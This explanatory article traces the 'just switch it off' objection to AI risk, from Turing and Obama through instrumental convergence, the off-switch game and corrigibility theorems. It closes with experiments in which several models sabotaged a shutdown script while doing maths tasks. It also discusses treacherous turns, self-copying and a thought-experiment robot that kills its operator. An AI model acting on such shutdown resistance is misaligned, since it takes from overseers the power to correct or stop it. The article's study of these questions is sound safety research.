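# The "just switch it off" objection to AI risk and how it declined

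## What did the objection claim, and who made it?

The "just switch it off" objection is a reply to warnings that artificial intelligence could become dangerous to people on a large scale. The argument is that people could stop a harmful AI system by cutting the power, because the system is a computer program and people control the electricity that computers need. The reply is about as old as the worry. Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power in a British radio talk in 1951, and Barack Obama joked about the power cord in 2016, while he was US president. Switching a system off has since become harder, because AI companies run their systems from many data centres at once, some developers publish theirs for anyone to copy, and businesses depend on them every day.

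Written out, the argument is short:

1. A dangerous AI is a program running on a machine.
2. The machine stops when it loses power.
3. People control the power.
4. So people can end the danger by cutting the power.

The objection is right that programs need machines and machines need power, which is true of every AI system anyone has built. But people's ability to cut the power doesn't guarantee that the danger will end, because someone who can reach a switch may get there too late or decide not to use it. Cutting the power also doesn't undo harm already done. If a program has emptied a bank account, shutting down the server won't return the money.

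People who make this objection accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could be dangerous, but claim that they could manage the danger by switching it off. Some other sceptics see no danger to manage, because they think that machines will never be very capable or that a computer cannot want anything. This difference matters in deciding who has made the objection, because its critics have sometimes attributed it to people who were saying something else.

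### What there is to switch off

A developer makes a model by running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, often for weeks or months on a large number of chips. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware and starts it. Each running copy is called an instance. A company with enough chips can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, and stopping one doesn't affect the file or the other instances.

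Most people use hosted AI models, which means that the weights stay on machines controlled by the developer or its cloud partners and users reach the model over a network. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that turning off your phone therefore does not shut down the AI you were talking to on it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, and anyone with the hardware can run the model without asking.

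An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. With a plain chatbot, a person reads the text and decides what to do about it, but an agent may have sent an email before anybody has read anything.

Given all this, "switching it off" can mean at least five different acts.

| Act | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an instance | One running copy | The weights and every other running copy |
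| Cutting off access | Use by one customer, one country or the public | The model, still available to whoever keeps access |
| Withdrawing a product | A service built on the model | The weights, and any other product that uses them |
| Halting training | Work on a new model | Every model that is already finished |
| Deleting weights | Any further run from that file | Copies of the file held elsewhere |

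Pulling the plug, as in the slogan, corresponds most closely to stopping an instance. This is the mildest act in the table, because whoever holds the weights can start another instance afterwards. Deleting the weights is the only act meant to be final, and it is final only if no one else has a copy. Halting training prevents a future system but leaves the present ones running. People who argue about whether AI "can be switched off" often have different acts in mind.

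### Four conditions behind the word "just"

A shutdown ends a danger only if four conditions are met. Someone must see the danger while there is still time to act (noticing). The people who act must be able to get at every copy that matters (reach). Those in charge must accept what they will lose by stopping the system (willingness). The system must not prevent the shutdown (compliance). This division is original to this reference and is meant to keep different failures separate.

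Each condition can fail while the others hold. A bank may have full control of its servers and never learn that a program on them is misbehaving. A government may be alarmed about an open-weight model and ready to act, but unable to find the copies. A company may know about the problem and control every machine, but keep the service running because its customers would otherwise leave. The machine doesn't need to resist in any of these cases. Films tend to show only the failure of compliance, with the computer locking the doors, which may be why people who find that picture silly also find the whole worry silly.

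A shutdown needs all four conditions, so moderate confidence in each one justifies less confidence in the shutdown itself. If, for illustration, each condition held nine times out of ten and they were independent, all four would hold about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice they are not independent. If people notice a danger late, the system has had longer to spread to other machines and its users have had longer to build their work around it, so it is harder to reach and people are less willing to switch it off. Conversely, an operator who watches a system closely, runs it on a few machines and keeps a backup ready improves three of the conditions at once.

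Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether they could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. He answered with six properties that make something hard to unplug. Rapidity means that the system gains power faster than people can react. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice it gaining power, or don't notice that the power serves harmful ends. Robustness means that the system has enough redundancy to survive the failure of any one part. Dependence means that removing the system would damage other things people value. Defence covers anything the system can use against an attempt to remove it, including cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda and legal protection. Expansionism means that the system replicates and grows.

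The two lists match fairly well. Rapidity and imperceptibility hinder noticing, and Sourbut treats them as one problem because good foresight can make up for slow reactions, and quick reactions can make up for poor foresight. Robustness and expansionism limit reach, and dependence reduces willingness. Defence mostly affects compliance, though a credible threat of retaliation would reduce willingness by making people afraid to try.

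Sourbut's list also explains where the difficulty comes from, and much of it comes from ordinary good engineering. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, so they plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines and make sure the service keeps running. This makes unplugging less effective even when the engineers aren't thinking about AI risk, and Sourbut saw no clear remedy for it. He deliberately set aside whether a system would have a motive to avoid shutdown, which he regarded as separate from the mechanics. He expected the first real pressure against unplugging to come from people, out of emotional attachment as well as economic need.

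The four conditions make it more important to ask who the "we" that does the unplugging is, a question he raised and left mostly open. Different people may receive the alarm, control the machines, have the legal authority to shut them down, and pay for the shutdown. The objection is most convincing when one person standing next to one computer fills all of these roles.

### Turing's power switch

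Turing gave a talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio service, on 15 May 1951. Near the end, he discussed why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He said such a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and asked where that would leave them. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled.

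Turing was not making the objection, although his remark often looks like an early version of it. He mentioned the switch in an "even if" clause, to say that something unpleasant would remain even if it worked, and he did not say that it would. He went on to compare the prospect with being superseded by the pig or the rat, except that the machine was "much closer", almost certainly arriving within a thousand years if it arrived at all. This, he said, "can give us anxiety". Speakers on the subject customarily offered some comfort at this point by naming a human trait that no machine could ever imitate, but Turing declined to do so. The phrase "at strategic moments" also presupposes somebody who can tell which moments those are.

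Turing's fellow speakers saw no need for a switch because they considered machines more predictable than he did. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines the transcripts of the series, in which five British computing pioneers explained their work. Douglas Hartree, who opened it, told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and he cited Ada Lovelace's dictum that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. On that view, an unwelcome result is a mistake in the instructions, and the remedy is to correct them. Max Newman was less sure. He compared a computer following its program to a train following the points, but conceded that a programmer could write a routine of moderate length and be unable to predict its course. Turing, the only one of the three to mention turning off the power, went further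 and said that people may give a machine its orders without knowing what the consequences will be.

The computers of the time could easily be switched off. Maurice Wilkes, who designed the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, closed the series by remarking that the electronic digital computers then in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand. EDSAC contained 3,000 valves, and Jones notes that in its early days it typically ran for only minutes between failures. Even the memory had to be constantly renewed by the circuits. One common design kept pulses circulating through tubes of mercury, and another kept refreshing a pattern of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. Both lost their contents when the power was cut. The program survived on paper tape, but the tape was in the same building and under the control of the same people.

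So all four conditions held, and nobody had to think about them separately. A program that misbehaved did so on one machine with no outside connection, near the people who had written it, and stopping it lost somebody an afternoon's calculation. Later generations had much the same experience with desktop computers, where holding down the power button stopped a frozen program. That experience is a good basis for believing that a computer can be switched off, but only if it is a desktop computer.

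### Schmidt and Obama in 2016

By 2016, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both warned about AI that outgrows human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a widely read book on the subject, *Superintelligence*. In June of that year, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, answered a question about their fears at the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he first said that Hawking and Musk were brilliant but that neither was a computer scientist. Gizmodo quoted his response to the scenario in which computers become so smart that they want to destroy people: "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?"

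Schmidt, who knew a great deal about running computers in bulk, stated the objection plainly here. He explicitly mentioned people noticing the problem and assumed they would be willing to act. He also thought more than he usually gets credit for about whether people could reach the AI, since he went on to imagine a race between people turning computers off and the AI relocating. He meant this to sound far-fetched, but people could lose such a race. His conclusion therefore depended on how fast the AI could move and how fast people could follow it, which having a power switch does not settle.

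Barack Obama gave a better-known version a few months later. As president, he guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired*, and according to MIT News, his conversation with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, appeared online on 12 October. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, reproduced the exchange. Ito said that general AI would need a dozen or two separate breakthroughs, so people could watch for them as they came. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", laughed, and added that at the first sign of a breakthrough that person should "yank that electricity out of the wall, man."

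Obama's remark about the cord was a joke, and it would be unfair to treat it as his policy. But it followed from what Ito had just said. If general AI arrives by a series of visible steps, someone can wait by the plug and only has to notice when to pull it. Elsewhere in the interview, Obama worried about a danger that pulling the cord would not solve, because an adversary would control both the program and its power supply. He imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get at nuclear codes and launch missiles, and he had told his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over the world than about hostile states and groups breaking into systems.

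Both men had some grounds for confidence at the time. Obama's example of advanced AI was a computer that plays Go. Such a program outputs moves on a board. It has no email account, no customers who would miss it overnight, and nothing to gain from running elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to stop it could do so and lose only a game of Go.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a related argument in *Scientific American*. He wrote that apocalyptic predictions have a historical success rate of zero and that AI was developing gradually, so there was "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". He was claiming that engineers would be able to build an off switch in time, whereas Schmidt and Obama spoke as if one already existed. Shermer also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI which wanted anything would be open to rewards and punishments, including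 punishments from people. In effect, Chorost was arguing that the machine would behave because people could hurt it. AI-risk theorists firmly disagreed, expecting a machine with something to lose to become more evasive rather than more obedient.

### What the sceptics of 2023 said

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the dispute to a far larger public. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 forum post arguing that AI could disempower humanity by rather boring means, put three well-known sceptics under the heading "Just turn the computer off, bro": Shermer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the economics writer Noah Smith. The heading describes a common attitude well but is a poor summary of the remarks it introduces.

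In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson discussed a proposed six-month moratorium on training larger models and wrote that the causal story from a training run for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the death of everyone "still has a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He did not say whether the off switch was one of those gaps. Smith, in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, argued that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which systems like ChatGPT could end humanity, and that language models were not the general intelligence that people had been worrying about. Because he denied that the models were dangerous, his argument did not depend on being able to switch them off. In his remark of that year, Shermer also denied any pathway from AI to extinction, but he began by calling the idea of halting AI ridiculous, which, read literally, is an argument against switching something off.

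None of these three passages contains the objection, although Shermer's earlier column comes close. Even the post explains its heading as the thought that AI systems are merely computer programs, that everyday computers are not dangerous, and that they have no arms or legs to hurt anyone with, which has little to do with electricity. This intuition is vaguer than Schmidt's and probably more common. It is also harder to argue with, because it includes no claim about who would notice what, or when.

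The meaning of "shut down" had changed since 2016, when Schmidt was talking about computers that were already misbehaving. Aaronson's title refers to shutting down scaling, the practice of training ever larger models, and the moratorium would have halted training while leaving every existing chatbot running. A person could consistently think that stopping a rogue program is easy and that stopping an industry is hopeless, or the reverse.

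Schmidt returned to the subject in December 2024, after he had left Google. Fortune (2024) reported that he told ABC News he expected AI to progress from assistants that handle particular tasks to systems that make decisions on their own. "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it," he said, and he warned that people would have to make sure the AI could not counteract the attempt. In Stockholm eight years earlier, he had cited the off switch as a reason not to worry. Well before that appearance, theorists of AI risk were already asking for what he asked for in 2024, that someone make sure the switch would work.

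## Why did AI-risk theorists reject it before such systems existed?

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the common belief that people who have built a machine can always interfere with it and change what it does. His reason for doubting the off switch did not involve machines fighting back.

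Wiener worried that operators with a working switch but no timely information "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Machines were already faster than people at some tasks without being any cleverer, and people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished. He compared this to driving, where the car may have hit a wall by the time the driver has seen it and reacted. He also compared it to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can no longer sense their position and so cannot stand up.

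One of his examples was a bottle factory run by a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing would have prevented him from switching the program off, but he did not notice the problem in time. Posting somebody beside the power cord, as Obama later suggested, would not have helped, because the factory would have seemed to be working normally.

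Wiener's evidence was weaker than his argument. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and said they had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. Anyone could still have switched one off in the middle of a game. But later theorists kept his conclusion that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He came closest to describing a machine that would not let people stop it when he remarked, in a comparison with slavery, that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

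### The chess robot

Half a century later, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) described such a machine, an imaginary robot that plays chess. He claimed that without special precautions it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

He chose chess because it sounds harmless. His conference talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning in a few lines. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A robot that is off plays no chess, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by the measure the robot uses to choose. It needs no fear of death and no instruction to protect itself. (Words such as "want" and "prefer" in this literature describe which actions a system picks, and do not imply that it feels anything.)

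Five years later, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, used the example to answer roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!" He added that if the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist also leads to more chess, and a goal that counts only games won doesn't penalize murder.

Omohundro used economics to explain why a real machine would choose like this. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Agents that choose in other ways can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and pay for the petrol each time. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove such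 flaws in themselves, and so become more like the rational agents in economics textbooks. This tendency is plausible but not guaranteed. Nick Bostrom similarly pointed out that an agent whose beliefs have probabilities that don't quite add up loses little by leaving them that way if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit the flaw with clever bets.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. He was predicting what careless design would produce, and he went on to recommend building machines with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected audiences to accept the problem and start designing around it. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, but that some audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted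 at him.

### Instrumental convergence, premise by premise

Bostrom gave the argument its general form in 2012. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, because those means improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Staying in operation is one such means, and acquiring resources is another. Applied to shutdown, the argument needs five premises:

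1. The agent has a goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It will achieve more of that goal if it keeps running than if somebody stops it.
3. It can tell that somebody may stop it, and it knows of an action that would make this less likely.
4. That action costs the goal less than the shutdown would.
5. Nothing else the agent is trying to achieve outweighs the benefit of the action.

An agent that meets all five premises, and chooses whatever best serves its goals, will take the action. The convergence claim is mainly about the second premise, which is supposed to hold for almost any goal that reaches into the future. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made the point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats his line.

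Some of these premises are weaker than others. A chatbot that answers one question and stops barely meets the first. Bostrom himself noted an exception to the second. Software can run in many copies, and an agent whose copies will keep pursuing the same goal loses little when somebody stops one of them. On that reasoning, theorists should expect less resistance to stopping a single instance than to deleting the weights. Omohundro thought that each copy would still usually protect itself, since it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The third and fourth premises depend on the circumstances. For example, a robot that would have to let the coffee boil over to guard its switch may do better to keep making coffee.

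The fifth premise has drawn the most criticism. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for human wishes, and that showing survival helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set. Suppose an office assistant program has two goals, to finish a spreadsheet and to do what its user asks. When the user tells it to stop, it has a reason to continue and a reason to stop, and instrumental convergence does not determine which is stronger.

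Thorstad finds a further gap between the thesis and the danger it is supposed to establish. The risk is existential only if the agent resists shutdown in the particular situations where continuing would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Such a catastrophe would badly set back a great many goals, so an agent with any of those goals might resist interruption during ordinary work but accept it when continuing would be catastrophic. To rule this out, a theorist must assume that the agent gives human welfare too little weight or none, and that assumption needs its own defence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made a related objection to Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), where he denied that building ethical behaviour into a machine is especially difficult.

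Omohundro could accept most of this, since his robot has only one goal. The two sides disagree about how closely real systems will resemble it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examined how much of the thesis holds for a rational agent whose desires are picked at random. He found that such an agent is still biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that preserve its present desires. This partly supports Bostrom, but a bias only makes those choices more likely. It doesn't show that nearly every agent will resist being switched off.

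Even if every premise holds, the argument is almost entirely about compliance. It gives a reason why a system would try to prevent a shutdown but leaves open whether it would succeed. A chess robot bolted to a table, with no network connection or arms, could have every reason to stay on and still lose power when somebody pulled the plug. The argument touches on reach only where Omohundro expects systems to spread copies across different places so that losing one matters less. It doesn't cover whether people would be willing to switch off a machine they rely on.

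In a TED talk reported in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said that switching a system off may be hard once people depend on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was. He also asked why the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better.

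Bostrom's book added the idea of a treacherous turn. As the Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* describes it, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. If that is possible, a weak system's good behaviour in shutdown tests proves little, because a system waiting until it was stronger would behave the same way as a cooperative one. The idea is also hard to refute by watching behaviour, since it predicts good behaviour for now. Testing it requires some way to look inside the system or to convince it that nobody can stop it any more.

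### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who included Russell, turned this dispute into a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an act, and a person has a switch that can stop it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to permit the act or press the switch. The robot tries to produce as much value for the person as it can, but it isn't certain what the person values.

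Suppose the robot thinks an act has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20 (the numbers are invented). Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the person knows which kind of act it is, the person allows the good act and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from the person's decision whether the act is good.

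Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the act is good, and the person stops every bad act but also wrongly stops one good act in five. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting is worth only 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6, so the robot disables the switch.

| The robot's belief and the person's judgement | Act at once | Switch itself off | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure the act is good; the person never errs | −2 | 0 | +6 |
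| 60% sure; the person stops one good act in five | −2 | 0 | +4.8 |
| 95% sure; the person never errs | +8.5 | 0 | +9.5 |
| 95% sure; the person stops one good act in five | +8.5 | 0 | +7.6 |

The robot does better without its switch only when it is confident that its action is good and its supervisor makes mistakes. In the last row, the supervisor prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, but blocks good acts worth 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9. The robot would keep its switch only if the supervisor wrongly stopped fewer than about 10.5% of good acts.

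Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either way. For a person who sometimes errs, and a robot whose estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

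Here π′ measures how much more likely the person becomes to permit an act as the act's true value rises, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and the person's discernment. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random. The second term should outweigh the first when, for example, a driverless car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. According to the paper, offering the child a conspicuous way to stop the car would be irresponsible.

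The result depends most of all on the robot having the person's good as its goal. Omohundro's chess robot has no such goal, so no amount of doubt about chess would make it hand over the switch. The robot must also be unsure what the person wants and believe that the person judges well enough. Designers cannot just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is unsure about everything is useless, and the problem gets worse as the robot has more options to choose from. The game also lasts only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether the act is worth doing.

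Later work has kept the central result but made it less reassuring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing a person with limited rationality will leave the switch working only if the robot is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the robot and the person each know things that the other does not. Giving either side more information can make the robot defer less as well as more.

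### Corrigibility and Thornley's theorem

The robot in the game keeps its switch because it is unsure that its own choices are right. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong sought a more robust safeguard. They started with an agent that has a fixed goal and looked for an addition to the goal that would make the agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour.

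As Thorstad restates the definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. This definition requires considerably more than a working off switch. An agent that would stop as soon as someone pressed the button would still fail the definition if it persuaded everyone not to press it.

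According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and his co-authors achieved, at best, an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. That safety is fragile because an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button, and a trivial advantage to either option would decide its choice.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, explained in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) why a better result is hard to get. His agent should shut down when somebody presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. His theorem, in Thorstad's statement of it, rests on six assumptions about the agent:

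- Its preference between two options does not change with what else is on offer.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better result.
- Moving probability between results that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards from there.
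- It does not care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows from the tampering.

From these, Thornley proves that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing, while one with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. For example, the button might have a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent interferes, and 90% if the agent reaches for it. If the agent values running at 8 and stopping at 5, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 6.5, interfering 7.7 and reaching for it 5.3. If the two values are reversed, reaching for it becomes the best choice. A competent agent will usually have some preference between running and stopping, and any such preference gives it a reason either to prevent the pressing or to cause it.

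Thorstad questions whether Thornley's proof describes the situation that matters, without disputing the proof itself. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to, so its preference before the command does not predict its behaviour afterwards. An emphatic request to shut down is also evidence that something is badly wrong, and an agent that cares about the consequences should revise its expectations when it receives one. An agent that cares about human wishes for their own sake will also rank obeying above tampering after a request, which violates Thornley's sixth assumption.

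In the off-switch game, a request to stop is evidence that the act is bad, but whether the robot obeys depends on how bad the outcome could be. The robot in the example is 95% sure that its act is good, and its supervisor stops every bad act and one good act in five. When the supervisor says stop, the robot's estimate that the act is bad rises from 5% to about 21% (0.05 ÷ 0.24). If the bad outcome is worth −20, the robot still expects to gain 3.75 by going ahead, so it does. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, going ahead is worth about −200, and the robot stops. It switches from going ahead to stopping when the bad outcome is worth less than −38.

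This partly vindicates Thorstad. He is writing about existential catastrophes, where the possible loss is so large that an agent should stop even if it thinks its supervisor is probably mistaken. But this holds only if the agent's own goals count the catastrophe as a loss and the agent thinks the supervisor might be right. A robot that cares only about chess would learn from the same request only that someone is about to interrupt its play. Thorstad acknowledges that the philosopher Sven Neth has contested the off-switch result in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). Another attempt to join the two models, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), notes that the standard shutdown problem lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown but doesn't let it defer to the person.

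Thornley's paper partly answers this by arguing that developers will find it difficult to create agents that always do what people want, and difficult to train an aversion to tampering with buttons directly. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of perfect obedience without coming close to causing a catastrophe after an explicit warning. His dog, he says, does not always do what he wants, but it will not eat him. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people have bred dogs for thousands of years and selected against those that attacked them, and a new kind of machine has no such record. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether an agent would give human wishes enough weight at the crucial moment, and the theorem does not settle that.

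### Counting the goals that fit the training

Another family of proofs is meant to show, by counting, that training leads to shutdown resistance. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), whose argument Thorstad also reconstructs, consider an agent that has learned to score well in every situation it met during training. Many different reward functions, which are rules that score each situation, would have produced the same performance. They differ only in the scores they give to situations the agent never met. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them.

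The agent then faces a new situation, where one option shuts it down and others lead to places it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of these places produces another function that fits the training equally well. Under the new function, an agent that values the future almost as much as the present does better by staying on, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly. Each additional place allows another swap, so with ten places, the functions that favour staying on outnumber the rest by roughly ten to one.

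The weak point is the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Thorstad imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will leave this one alone too, despite never having encountered an albino. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of leaving it alone would be at most one half, and would fall with each additional wrong thing the person could do with the snake. Trained models generalize to new cases much better than this assumption implies.

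*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar complaint about an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what an agent with particular values will do. The counting arguments do seem to fail as predictions about language models. Thorstad still accepts a more modest worry, that ordinary training may include few shutdown requests and few near-catastrophes, so a model has to generalize far from what it has learned elsewhere to handle them.

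### Training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs

If any preference between running and stopping causes trouble, a designer could try to build an agent that has no such preference. Thornley proposed this and called it POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a whole sequence of situations and actions. Such an agent may prefer two coins to one when both runs are the same length, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one.

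Having no preference between two runs differs from ranking them equally. Suppose the agent ranked a short run with one coin equal to a long run with one coin. Since it prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one, to be consistent it would also have to prefer the long run with two coins to the short run with one, which would give it a reason to prolong its life. POST avoids this because the agent doesn't rank runs of different lengths against each other, even as equals.

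Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, which are small board-like environments. As Thorstad describes it, an agent moves between squares collecting coins and can step on a button that postpones the end of the game. The training reward, called DReST, encourages the agent to choose at random between the available game lengths and to collect as many coins as it can in whichever length it gets. The researchers scored the agents for neutrality, which is highest when every length is equally likely, and for usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

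Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't show how much the agent gives up. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it did as well as possible within each game length. If the long game offers 100 coins instead, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and still gets the maximum score. Its loss can grow without limit as the long game's prize increases. Thorstad calls this a safety tax, meaning performance given up for safety, and notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

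How heavy the tax would be in practice depends on how often an agent can affect the length of its own run. If it never can, neutrality doesn't make it less useful. But ordinary tasks can give an agent this power. A delivery robot extends its run when it recharges its battery, and it would do its job badly if it tossed a coin over whether to recharge. A developer would want the robot to be neutral about the shutdown button but not about the battery, and a rule defined purely by the length of the run doesn't separate the two. Thorstad argues more broadly that nobody can judge whether such a tax is worthwhile without knowing how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

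### Which assumptions fit a language model?

Omohundro and Thornley were describing agents with stable, consistent preferences. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, without writing down a goal for it. The resulting preferences, if that is the right word, can shift with the phrasing of an instruction, as experimenters have found with shutdown instructions in particular. Such a model does not fit Thornley's first assumption well, and it is even less like a robot that cares only about chess. Thorstad's picture is closer. Because developers train the model to follow requests and it has absorbed a great deal of text about what people want, it is reasonable to expect respect for human wishes among whatever goals it has.

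Thorstad's picture also has a weakness. He supports it with evidence that models learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, but a model may understand that its user wants it to stop and still act on something else, much as a person can understand a parking sign and park there anyway. The outcome in both Thorstad's cases and Thornley's depends on how much weight the system gives a request, which is separate from how well it understands the request.

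The older theory also fits agents better than chatbots. When developers train a model to finish long tasks with tools, they reward it for getting past obstacles, and the model can treat a shutdown in the middle of a task as another obstacle. The first two premises of instrumental convergence then hold for the length of the task, even if the model has no lasting goals. Developers usually also train the model to obey its users, which works against resisting shutdown, and no theorem can predict which effect is stronger in a given model.

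## Do today's models resist being shut down?

In 2025, researchers began to measure which effect is stronger. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published first results that year and a full paper in 2026. They gave thirteen leading models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message told the model that its next fetch would start a script that shut it down. Shutdown here meant stopping a single instance of the model. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted the run as resistance.

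According to Thorstad, the study's three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user's message also told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs, which is harder to explain. Telling Grok 4 to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished lowered its rate only to 67%, but an instruction that shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2%.

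*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total and a peak interference rate of 97% when models were explicitly instructed not to interfere. Thorstad's lower figure of 72% is for an instruction in the user's message. Palisade also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, and this may explain the difference.

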